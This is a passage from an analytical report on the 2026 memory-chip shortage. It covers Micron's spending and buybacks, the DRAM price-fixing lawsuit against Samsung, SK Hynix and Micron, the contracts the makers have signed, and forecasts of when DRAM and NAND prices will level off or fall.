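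Micron also expects to have far more cash than it plans to spend on fabs. On Micron's June analyst call, Reitzes of Melius Research said the company's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, would exceed $30 billion in the following quarter. At that rate, Micron could buy back about 10% of its shares in a year for $120 billion, based on its market value of $1.2 trillion. That is more than twice the roughly $50 billion Micron has since said it will spend on buildings and equipment in fiscal 2027.

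Reitzes thought Micron was promising shareholders all of its free cash flow. Murphy, the finance chief, said buybacks would be the main way Micron returned cash but didn't commit to a percentage, according to *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. Micron also planned to keep enough cash to invest "through all seasons".

The buybacks are weak evidence that Micron is holding back chips today, since extra money has saved only months on fabs already under construction. They are better evidence that it is limiting supply in the 2030s, because it is choosing not to use the same cash to start more buildings now.

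A large maker can have a reason to hold back even without speaking to its rivals. Suppose one maker raises the world's DRAM supply by 1%, and this lowers prices by 3%. The maker sells more chips but earns less on the ones it was already selling. The table uses each company's share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a stand-in for its share of output.

| Maker that expands | Market share | Increase in its output | Change in its revenue |
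|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 2.6% | −0.4% |
| SK Hynix | 29% | 3.4% | +0.3% |
| Micron | 21% | 4.8% | +1.6% |
| CXMT | 9% | 11.1% | +7.8% |

Samsung's revenue would fall if it sold more, even before counting the cost of the new fab. SK Hynix would gain almost nothing. CXMT would gain the most, and its plans are very ambitious for its size, although Chinese government support also helps explain them. If prices fell by only 1%, all four would gain revenue, so the result depends heavily on how sensitive prices are to supply.

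American law allows companies to restrain themselves in this way if each decides independently. Lawyers use the term "conscious parallelism" for competitors in a concentrated market watching one another and independently making similar moves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits competitors from agreeing to make those moves.

### Earlier price-fixing cases

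DRAM makers have broken that law before. Between 1998 and 2002, several fixed the prices they charged large computer makers. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $300 million fine, and Hynix (now SK Hynix) paid $185 million. The European Commission later imposed fines of €331 million, according to Clubic's *Entente présumée sur les prix de la RAM* (2026). Micron cooperated with the investigators and escaped the fines, though some recent press reports list it among the companies that pleaded guilty.

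A second set of lawsuits accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. A federal court dismissed the claims of consumers and other indirect buyers, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Companies that had bought DRAM directly then dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, an account by O'Melveny, the law firm that defended Samsung.

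These companies once fixed prices as a cartel, but that is weak evidence about whether they did so again after most of the managers had changed. The 2022 ruling shows how hard it is to build a case from similar behavior alone.

### The 2026 lawsuit

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states sued the three makers in a federal court in California on June 25, 2026. They allege that the makers cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, gave up DDR4 and then failed to expand production of ordinary DRAM while its price rose by 697% in 18 months. The makers asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

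On November 14, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing Samsung and SK Hynix of conspiring over DRAM supply. At this stage, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide whether they plausibly suggest an agreement. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) describes how Wise treated each claim.

| Allegation | Judge's view |
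|---|---|
| All three cut production in 2022–23 | Parallel conduct, despite Samsung's delay |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough alone, since HBM was more profitable |
| They locked in HBM contracts and didn't expand ordinary DRAM despite record prices | Suggests an agreement |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new fabs | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided to leave DDR4 within one quarter | Suggests an agreement |
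| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly supports a conspiracy claim |
| They made similar public statements to investors | Doesn't help the plaintiffs |
| They met at industry conferences | Not relied on |

The slump makes the production cuts look less like collusion. SK Hynix and Micron announced theirs three weeks apart in late 2022, but Samsung waited about four and a half months, until April 2023, when its quarterly operating profit had fallen by 96%. If Samsung had agreed with the others to cut production, it would have had little reason to wait until its profit had fallen so far.

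The DDR4 exit also has a possible innocent explanation. In an interview reported in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing runs counter to market* (Lee, 2026), the chip analyst Jim Handy said that CXMT's aggressive entry into DDR4 in 2023 helped drive the three big makers out of that market. The makers made a similar argument in court, but Wise didn't accept it at this stage because the complaint doesn't include anything about fear of Chinese competition. The makers can still produce evidence for it later.

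The questions sent to customers are harder to explain. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) says the questionnaires asked how customers planned to use the DRAM they ordered. Any maker might ask this in a shortage to find out who was ordering more than they needed. That doesn't explain why three companies would start asking at nearly the same time and in nearly the same words, although one could have obtained another's form from a shared customer. The makers blamed the AI boom, but Wise noted that the boom had begun years before the questionnaires.

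The ruling "does not mean that the defendants are guilty", as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron, Samsung* points out. The makers have until December 7 to answer the complaint, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027. The case is still a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs don't yet represent other buyers.

Two official actions from July 2026 are easy to confuse with an inquiry into DRAM prices. South Korean prosecutors searched the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas, which supply the small interface chips on memory modules (Hsiao, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas as memory-interface chip probe goes*, 2026). The prosecutors suspect these suppliers of fixing the prices they charged customers such as Samsung, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*涉嫌“串通价格”*, 2026),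 so the DRAM makers may be victims in that case. On the same day, the US International Trade Commission opened an inquiry into DRAM products, but it concerns patents that Samsung and several of its customers may have infringed (每日经济新闻, *重磅！美国正式对DRAM设备及其下游产品和组件启动337调查，三星电子、谷歌、英伟达等为列名被告*, 2026).

### What the makers are doing now

The best evidence against the charge that memory makers are choosing to build slowly is their recent spending. Micron's capital budget for fiscal 2027 is more than three and a half times what it spent in 2025, and it has brought forward equipment orders. SK Hynix has placed a record order for EUV machines, and Samsung is ahead of its original schedule at P5. The two Korean companies have also announced a plan with South Korea's president that *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure while Apple profits* (Lin, 2026) describes as the country's largest chip expansion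 ever.

This spending is strong evidence against a continuing agreement to limit capacity. Companies that wanted to keep memory scarce into the 2030s would be unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on buildings that will make it cheaper. But the spending doesn't refute the lawsuit, which is mostly about what the makers did between 2022 and early 2026. They could have restrained supply then, with or without an agreement, and started expanding once prices were high enough.

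Handy also rejects the idea that makers set their own prices. In October, Elon Musk called unnamed memory makers "extortionate" while praising Micron as "reasonable". Handy replied that a maker that charged less than the others would immediately sell all its chips to the first buyers and have none left for its other customers. His argument explains why all the makers charge high prices during a shortage, but not what causes the shortage.

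### Why a maker may build the shell first

Much of the new money pays for buildings that may stand partly empty for a while. The building takes up most of the time needed to set up a factory but only 20 to 40% of the money, so a company that puts it up early can respond quickly to demand without committing to buy the machines in advance.

Suppose a fab costs $25 billion, of which $7.5 billion is for the shell and $17.5 billion is for machines. Over its life, it will earn $40 billion after running costs if demand stays strong and $10 billion if demand is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the company waits to start the building until it is sure of demand, it misses the boom.

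| Plan | Result if demand is strong | Result if demand is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the shell and machines now | +$15 billion | −$15 billion | 0 |
| Build the shell, buy machines only if demand is strong | +$15 billion | −$7.5 billion | +$3.75 billion |
| Build nothing until demand is certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building the shell first is the best plan in this example because the company avoids spending $17.5 billion on machines that would earn only $10 billion. A real company has less freedom, since it may have to order EUV machines more than a year before it needs them.

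A company that wanted to keep prices high could take the same approach, announcing a huge fab, finishing the building and then installing machines slowly. Outsiders can tell the difference only once there is finished cleanroom space to fill. SK Hynix's first Yongin cleanroom, due to open in February 2027, will be an early test. If SK Hynix leaves most of it empty through 2027 while customers are still short of memory and machines are available, the case for deliberate restraint will be stronger. If it is waiting for deliveries from ASML, the empty space will be very weak evidence of restraint.

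### How investors reacted to higher spending

Executives also have to consider shareholders, who tend to worry about overbuilding. Micron's shares fell sharply on February 17, 2026, the first trading day after the Wall Street Journal reported on the $200 billion plan. *Micron slides despite AI demand surge as $200 bln expansion raises capex* suggested that investors feared the size and length of the spending, lower free cash flow and a glut later in the cycle. One weakness in the outlet's interpretation is that the sum was not news, since Micron had announced it eight months earlier.

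The evidence from March is better because investors did learn something new. Micron said it would spend more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and promised another large increase for 2027. Bloomberg reported that the spending overshadowed a generally upbeat forecast.

Micron's shares fell again in July. Samsung and SK Hynix had just announced their expansion plans, and Micron raised its own American plan on July 9. Samsung's shares were down 8.59% on July 16, the day after the Korean searches and the start of the American patent inquiry. The patent inquiry named Samsung but not Micron, so it doesn't explain well why both companies' shares fell. Fear of a future glut could explain both falls, but so could doubts about AI spending or profit-taking after a long rise, and the timing alone doesn't show which was responsible.

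These investors worry about competition as well as spending. In October, shares in all three makers fell after CXMT made progress on a new memory chip design, according to Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026).

If investors sell whenever a memory maker announces more fabs, its managers have another reason to hold back, even without an agreement with competitors. This pressure doesn't seem to have been decisive at Micron, which raised its spending forecast again after March.

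### Who pays if AI demand falls?

The largest risk for memory makers is that cloud companies will cut their spending just as the new fabs open. Handy thinks a slowdown is likely because these companies aren't yet earning a return on their data centers, but says no one can know when it will come.

Micron's take-or-pay contracts move part of this risk to its customers. If demand collapses, customers still owe Micron at least $150 billion over the life of the contracts. That makes building safer for Micron and makes fear of a slump a weaker excuse for not building. But the contracts signed by September cover only a little over 35% of the revenue Micron expects through 2030.

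The contracts would probably hold in a mild downturn. Customers have put up $32 billion, about 21% of the contracts' minimum value. Suppose a customer still has to buy $100 of memory at the contract's lowest price and would lose a $21 deposit by leaving. If the market price of that memory falls to $85, leaving would cost $106 including the lost deposit, so the customer would stay. If it falls to $70, leaving would cost $91, so the customer would save money unless Micron sued for the rest.

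Prices have fallen further than that in past slumps. Micron will also return most of the deposits in the second half of the contracts, so its protection will be weakest around 2029 and 2030, when many of the new fabs should be running.

A court can enforce a contract only against a customer that can pay. Makers of solar panels signed similar long contracts for silicon before its price collapsed around 2011. One supplier, Hemlock Semiconductor, won a judgment of almost $800 million against a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld in 2016, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year. The biggest cloud companies are much richer than SolarWorld was, but an AI company that relies on borrowed money would be a greater risk.

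Micron might also choose not to enforce every contract. It will want to sell to the same few customers in the next boom, so it could accept lower prices or later deliveries in return for a longer agreement. And customers that do take their full volumes in a glut will buy less from other suppliers, which pushes down the price of the memory Micron sells without a contract.

### What would separate caution from collusion?

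High prices, slow construction and similar decisions can't show whether the memory makers are colluding, because companies that were only being cautious would produce them too. The makers' internal records are more useful evidence. In September, the makers argued that the plaintiffs had no "smoking gun" and no evidence that the companies had privately exchanged information. But *삼전·하이닉스 D램 담합소송…각하 실패 땐 내부자료 열린다* (서, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs could get internal documents if the motion to dismiss failed, which it since has.

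The makers' demand forecasts from 2023 to 2025 would be especially useful evidence. If Micron's planners expected weak demand and its managers delayed fabs for that reason, the company made a cautious mistake. If the planners predicted a shortage and the managers still held back, they may have decided on their own to limit supply because more chips would lower prices, which is legal. A message from a rival promising to hold back too would suggest an agreement.

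Records of when each maker learned of its rivals' plans would help explain the DDR4 exit. A maker that decided to leave after a rival's public announcement was responding to public information, but one that knew of the decision beforehand would have to explain how it found out. The customer questionnaires may be the easiest to trace, since drafts and emails should show whether each company wrote its own, copied one that a customer had passed on, or received one directly from a competitor.

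## When is the shortage likely to ease?

Most of the research firms and banks that published forecasts in November 2026 expected prices for ordinary DRAM to level off in 2027 or fall in 2028. NAND prices could start falling in early 2027. Buyers will probably have to wait until late 2028 to get as much DRAM as they want. Micron says supply will be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and gives no end date. These dates are all uncertain, since several forecasters moved theirs by six months or more during 2026.

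### Prices can level off long before the shortage ends

Headlines about the end of the shortage can refer to prices no longer rising, prices falling, or buyers getting all the memory they want. These events may happen a year or more apart.

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast for the first event. The last column of the table shows the price after each later increase, with the fourth quarter of 2026 set at 100.

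| Quarter | Expected rise in ordinary DRAM prices | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 100 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 108–131 |

A laptop maker renewing its contract at the end of 2027 would therefore pay 8 to 31% more than a year earlier, even though prices would have almost stopped rising by then.

Prices can also level off while memory is still scarce. Long-term agreements now cover 60 to 70% of supply, a TrendForce expert told a Goldman Sachs webinar on October 27, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Some of these agreements cap prices, so a buyer already paying the maximum won't pay more next quarter even if the shortage continues.

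According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), HBM prices are still catching up with the rises of late 2025 and 2026 because makers negotiate them only once a year. The TrendForce expert expected the average HBM price to rise by 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit. AI processor makers could face their steepest price increase in the same year that server and PC memory prices level off.

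The second event, falling prices, can also come before the third. Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to be 1.2% short of demand in 2028, but it expects SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM prices to fall 19% that year. This is plausible because buyers who expect lower prices next quarter use up their stocks and put off new orders. Makers with new fabs to fill then have to compete for the remaining orders.

A fall of that size would still leave memory very expensive. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 in September 2026. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecast, it would cost about $64 at the end of 2027, and a 19% fall would bring the price down to $52, six times what it was in October 2025. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* likewise tells readers to temper their expectations.

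### What the memory makers expect

Micron has pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage with each update. In December 2025, it expected tight conditions to last beyond 2026. By June, it expected them to last beyond 2027, Fortune reported. In September, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that conditions would be "much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028" and that Micron had no "line of sight" to a balanced market, according to *Micron Blew Past Estimates* (Ehsan, 2026). He said this outlook already accounted for the cleanrooms the industry plans to add, according to 鲍奕龙's translated transcript.

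The two Korean makers broadly agree. In October, Samsung told investors that the shortage would continue in 2028, and SK Hynix said that demand was twice supply.

All three companies gain when customers expect a long shortage, but they also have information that outsiders lack. Mehrotra said in November that customers wanted more memory over the next five years than Micron could promise them, according to the Chinese news report *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). But customers tend to order too much during a shortage, so these requests probably overstate what they would buy.

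Team Group, a Taiwanese company, buys memory chips to make memory modules. Its head, Chen Ching-wen, expects the shortage to get worse until the end of 2027 and sees no sign of falling prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. Team Group suffers when it can't get chips, but his forecast could also help it sell modules, because customers who expect higher prices tend to buy sooner.

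### What outside forecasters expect

In the central case of TrendForce's latest forecast, from November 27, contract prices for ordinary DRAM first fall broadly in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In a weaker case, companies buy fewer servers and run down their stocks of memory, and the fall comes one quarter earlier. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains that even in the central case, prices fall because server shipments grow more slowly while the supply of memory keeps rising.

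TrendForce gave three reasons why companies had become more cautious that autumn:

- Changes in American policy could slow the construction of data centers.
- Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, which are companies that rent out AI processors.
- International tensions could affect where advanced chips go and who can rent computing power.

None of these had reduced demand much by late November, and TrendForce said it couldn't yet tell how large the effects would be.

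Counterpoint similarly expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, said in September that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). It expects the memory market to keep growing through 2028 and says it may shrink in 2029.

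On November 23, Goldman Sachs published the most detailed figures. The table combines numbers from a Taiwanese news report, *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成* (陳, 2026), with those in 张's article.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in DRAM demand | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| DRAM shortfall | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary DRAM prices (SK Hynix) | – | +32% | −19% |
| NAND prices | – | +20% | −21% |

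Goldman agrees with Micron that memory will be scarce in 2027, which it describes as the tightest year in more than 15 years. They disagree about 2028, when the outcome depends on a few percentage points of demand growth. Goldman expects supply to grow by 22% that year, partly because it expects CXMT's output to rise by 32%. If demand grew by 24% again instead of 17%, the shortfall would widen to about 6.6%, and Micron would be right. If demand grew by only 10%, the market would have a surplus of about 5%.

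The earliest forecast is from Karl Ackerman, an analyst at the French bank BNP Paribas, who expects the market to approach balance as soon as mid-2027, about a year earlier than he had previously forecast. He cites new capacity, weak demand for PCs and phones, and doubts about how much cloud companies will invest in 2028. His date depends heavily on weaker demand, because new fabs alone can hardly balance the market by mid-2027, when the first Boise fab will just be finishing its first wafers.

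In early December, Goldman raised its rating on Micron's shares after they had fallen. It still expected DRAM to be scarce through 2027 and still warned about 2028, according to IT-Times' *Goldman Sachs sieht Micron im Aufwind* (2026).

| Forecaster, date in 2026 | When DRAM eases | Main basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, September | No date; 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | Customers' requests and its own plans | Sells memory |
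| Team Group, November | Not before the end of 2027 | Its own purchases | Buys chips, sells modules |
| Sigmaintell, September | Gap much smaller in 2027 | New capacity and changing demand | Sells research |
| Counterpoint, November | Prices stable from mid-2027 | Market research | Sells research |
| TrendForce, November | Prices flat in late 2027, falling in early 2028 | Orders and contract prices | Sells research to buyers and makers |
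| Goldman Sachs, November | Prices fall in 2028; supply still 1.2% short | Model of supply and demand | Does business with investors and chip companies |
| BNP Paribas, November | Near balance from mid-2027 | Analyst's estimate | Does business with investors and chip companies |

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with those of the makers, but the forecasts differ partly because they refer to different events. TrendForce was forecasting when prices will fall, while Micron was talking about when supply will match demand. Both could be right if prices start to fall in 2028 while some customers are still waiting for chips.

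### NAND is the first test

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then to fall for all types of NAND from the second quarter. Micron expects NAND to stay scarce in 2027 and 2028. The two forecasts can't both hold for long, and buyers will know the first-quarter prices by spring.

Micron expects the industry to ship around 25% more NAND bits in 2027, and TrendForce expects output to grow by 25 to 30%, so most of their disagreement is about demand. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for data center SSDs in mid-quarter, partly because they couldn't get enough AI processors and partly because they already had stock. North American cloud companies ordered more, but not enough to make up the difference.

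Some Chinese cloud companies also cut their orders for server DRAM, but North American companies quickly took the chips. This is good evidence that DRAM was still scarce in November.

Phone and PC makers had also begun to put less NAND storage in their products by the spring, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. TrendForce expects them to cut further to limit their own price increases.

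### How long does it take to close a gap?

The time depends on how much of demand the makers can meet now and how much faster supply grows than demand. Suppose supply meets a share *f* of demand, supply grows at a yearly rate *s*, and demand grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years, supply has grown by a factor of (1 + *s*)^*t* and demand by (1 + *g*)^*t*. They are equal when:

*t* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln((1 + *s*)/(1 + *g*))

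If demand grows as fast as supply, the gap never closes.

The best-known estimate of *f* comes from a Nikkei Asia report in the spring of 2026. In *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*, Mujtaba interpreted the report to mean that makers would meet only 60% of DRAM demand. If *f* is 0.6 and supply grows by 30% a year, the gap would take about 3 years to close if demand grew by 10% a year, and 6.4 years if it grew by 20%.

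| Share of demand met | Supply +30%, demand +10% | Supply +30%, demand +20% | Supply +25%, demand +20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (SK Hynix, October 2026) | 4.1 years | 8.7 years | 17 years |
| 60% (Nikkei, spring 2026) | 3.1 years | 6.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% (Goldman, for 2027) | 4 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 98.5% (TrendForce, for 2026) | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |

The last row uses the middle of a range from TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), which puts the 2026 shortfall at only 1 to 2% and forecasts that it will widen in 2027. The result depends far more on the size of the shortfall than on the growth rates, and published figures for the shortfall range from under 2% to 50%.

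Nikkei's 60% may be the share of the needed increase in production, rather than of total demand, that makers were on course to supply. Mujtaba also passes on two growth rates from the report. Makers would have to raise production by 12% a year to keep up with demand, but Counterpoint expected an increase of only 7.5%, which is 62.5% of what was needed. Supply would then fall behind demand by about 4% a year (1.075 ÷ 1.12 = 0.96), similar to Goldman's shortfall. This is a guess about Nikkei's method, but it would explain how forecasters could publish gaps of 40% and 4% for the same industry.

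Goldman's numbers give the most useful date for the end of the shortage. Its forecast of a 5.1% shortfall in 2027, combined with its growth rates for 2028, implies that supply will match demand about 1.25 years after the middle of 2027, in the autumn of 2028. Some of the new fabs will be increasing output by then, but most of the extra supply will still come from older ones.

### "Demand" depends on the price

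Buyers want less memory when it costs more, but the formula assumes that demand grows at a steady rate regardless of price. Suppose PC makers want to build 100 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. They need 1,600 gigabytes but can get only 960, or 60%. Memory prices rise, so they put 12 gigabytes in each laptop, and higher laptop prices reduce sales to 80. They now need 960 gigabytes and can buy all of it. The shortage has technically ended with no increase in supply, but 20 customers have no new laptop and the other 80 have less memory than they wanted.

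This is probably the main reason the estimates differ so much. SK Hynix's customers may be describing what they want, while TrendForce and Goldman may be counting something closer to what customers will buy at current prices. Neither estimate is wrong, but only the second kind of gap helps much in predicting where prices will go next.

Some of the missing demand would come back if memory became cheaper. People who put off buying a laptop in 2026 may buy one in 2028, and its maker may go back to installing 16 gigabytes of memory. Those purchases would slow the fall in prices and keep fabs busy for longer.

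Stockpiling can also make demand look larger than it is. In the second quarter of 2026, American cloud companies accumulated DRAM because they couldn't get enough general-purpose processors to finish their servers. TrendForce found that they kept buying anyway because they expected a shortage in 2027.

Even small changes in buyers' stocks matter when the gap between supply and demand is only a few percent. Suppose buyers use 100 units of memory a quarter and makers produce 102. If buyers want to add 7 units to their stocks, they order 107 and the market is about 5% short. If they later decide to cut their stocks by 7 units, they order 93 while still using 100, and makers have 9 units they can't sell. A shortage that grew partly out of fear could therefore end within a quarter or two, well before new fabs reach full output.

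### How long can cloud companies keep paying?

Server memory and HBM account for 51% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). The biggest cloud companies' budgets therefore matter more for DRAM prices than phone or PC sales. In August, TrendForce expected these companies to raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

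The table works out what this means if total spending in 2025 was 100.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

For memory to take 68% of the total that TrendForce expected cloud companies to spend in 2027, they would have to spend more than twice as much on memory as in 2026, and about 9% less on everything else, including processors, buildings and power. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's July forecast that server shipments would grow by more than 17% that year. Either cloud companies will spend more in total than TrendForce expected, or memory's share will be lower than 68%. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue in 2027, which makes the lower share more likely.

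Server buyers' spending on memory must keep growing for prices to stay where they are. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. If server buyers spent the same amount as in 2026, the average price per bit would have to fall by about 21% (1 ÷ 1.27 = 0.79) for the makers to sell everything.

Cloud companies can still raise their budgets, but by less than before. TrendForce noted in July that some were already spending more than their businesses brought in. Cloud companies can also use less memory in each machine, and server makers had begun to economize by June. 华尔街见闻 carried a report in October that Nvidia would use shorter, eight-layer HBM4 stacks in its Rubin Ultra processors. If Nvidia does this across a whole product line, it could free as many wafers as a new fab adds in its first months.

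The case for continued growth in demand is also strong. Micron expects server shipments to rise by a percentage in the high teens in both 2026 and 2027. In November, Goldman raised its forecasts for server DRAM demand by 17% for 2027 and 18% for 2028. It now expects demand for server DRAM other than HBM to grow by 63% in 2026, 32% in 2027 and 21% in 2028. Even the 21% growth in 2028 would be close to the growth it expects in total DRAM supply that year.

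Weak sales of phones and PCs ease the shortage by leaving more chips for servers, but this doesn't help people who can't afford a new phone. TrendForce expects shipments of smartphones and notebooks to fall again in 2027. Goldman expects PC makers to buy 2% less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, though it expects phone makers to buy 8% more.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

TrendForce publishes forecasts often enough that its record can be checked. The October 2025 forecast comes from TrendForce (2025), the early 2026 forecasts from I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, and the May forecast from TrendForce (2026). The latest revenue figures come from 观点网's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). The 2026 revenue figures among these are calculated from TrendForce's 2027 forecasts and growth rates.

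| Forecast | When made | Prediction | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in server shipments, 2026 | October 2025 | About 4% | 17% |
| Memory revenue, 2026 | Early 2026 | $552 billion | About $1,005 billion |
| Memory revenue, 2027 | Early 2026 | $843 billion | $1,569 billion |
| DRAM revenue, 2026 | May 2026 | $619 billion | About $680 billion |
| NAND supply loosens | July 2026 | Second half of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
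| DRAM prices stop rising | October 2026 | After the first half of 2028 | Second half of 2027 |

TrendForce predicted in late 2025 that DDR5 prices would rise throughout 2026. It was right about the direction but badly underestimated the size of the boom, mainly because it expected far fewer servers. Micron's forecast has held up better. The company said in December 2025 that the shortage would last beyond 2026, which is now almost certain.

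Until the summer, TrendForce kept having to raise its forecasts, but in the autumn the forecasting errors changed direction. Between late October and late November, it brought forward the end of DRAM price increases by at least half a year. It did so because its view of demand had changed, as hardly any new factory space had opened in the meantime. Ackerman moved his date for a balanced market by about a year for similar reasons.

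A forecast that can move by half a year in one month is too unstable to plan around. Forecasters also tend to follow recent news, so the November forecasts may have overreacted to a few weeks of cautious orders, just as the early 2026 forecasts probably relied too much on the slow growth of previous years. DRAM contract prices will probably first fall between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, most likely in early 2028.

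### Why shop prices may fall later

Nearly all of these forecasts are for contract prices. Shop prices depend mostly on module makers, which can't get enough chips under contract. Chen said Team Group had contracts but had to buy extra chips on the spot market, where prices were 30 to 50% higher. Han (2026) reports in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that memory makers' long-term agreements with other customers have made this worse.

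Shop prices may still be catching up with contract prices. A 32-gigabyte pair of DDR5 modules cost an average of $675 in the United States in late November, and the price was still rising, according to Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*. Such a pair normally contains 16 chips of 16 gigabits each, which alone would cost $768 at September's contract price of $48 per chip. If both figures are right, shops were selling memory for less than it would cost to replace, probably because they or the module makers had bought the chips months earlier. As they restock, shop prices could keep rising for a while after contract prices level off.

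Lower chip prices also take time to reach buyers. A module maker that buys chips at the peak needs weeks or months to turn them into modules and sell them, and it will try not to sell at a loss. Laptop makers often leave a model's price unchanged for many months, and after a year of high costs they may keep some of the savings when memory gets cheaper.

Shops could see relief sooner if buyers stop competing for the last available chips, because the spot premium can disappear before contract prices start to fall. If the premium is 30 to 50%, spot prices would fall by 23 to 33% on reaching the contract price. Module makers would then pay much less for their extra chips, and competition would push them to pass on some of the savings.

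Buyers also have to check what they get for their money. GeekRadar gives the example of a laptop that keeps its price while its storage shrinks from 1 terabyte to 512 gigabytes. Such cuts reduce demand for NAND and help bring down its contract price, but the laptop buyer doesn't pay any less.
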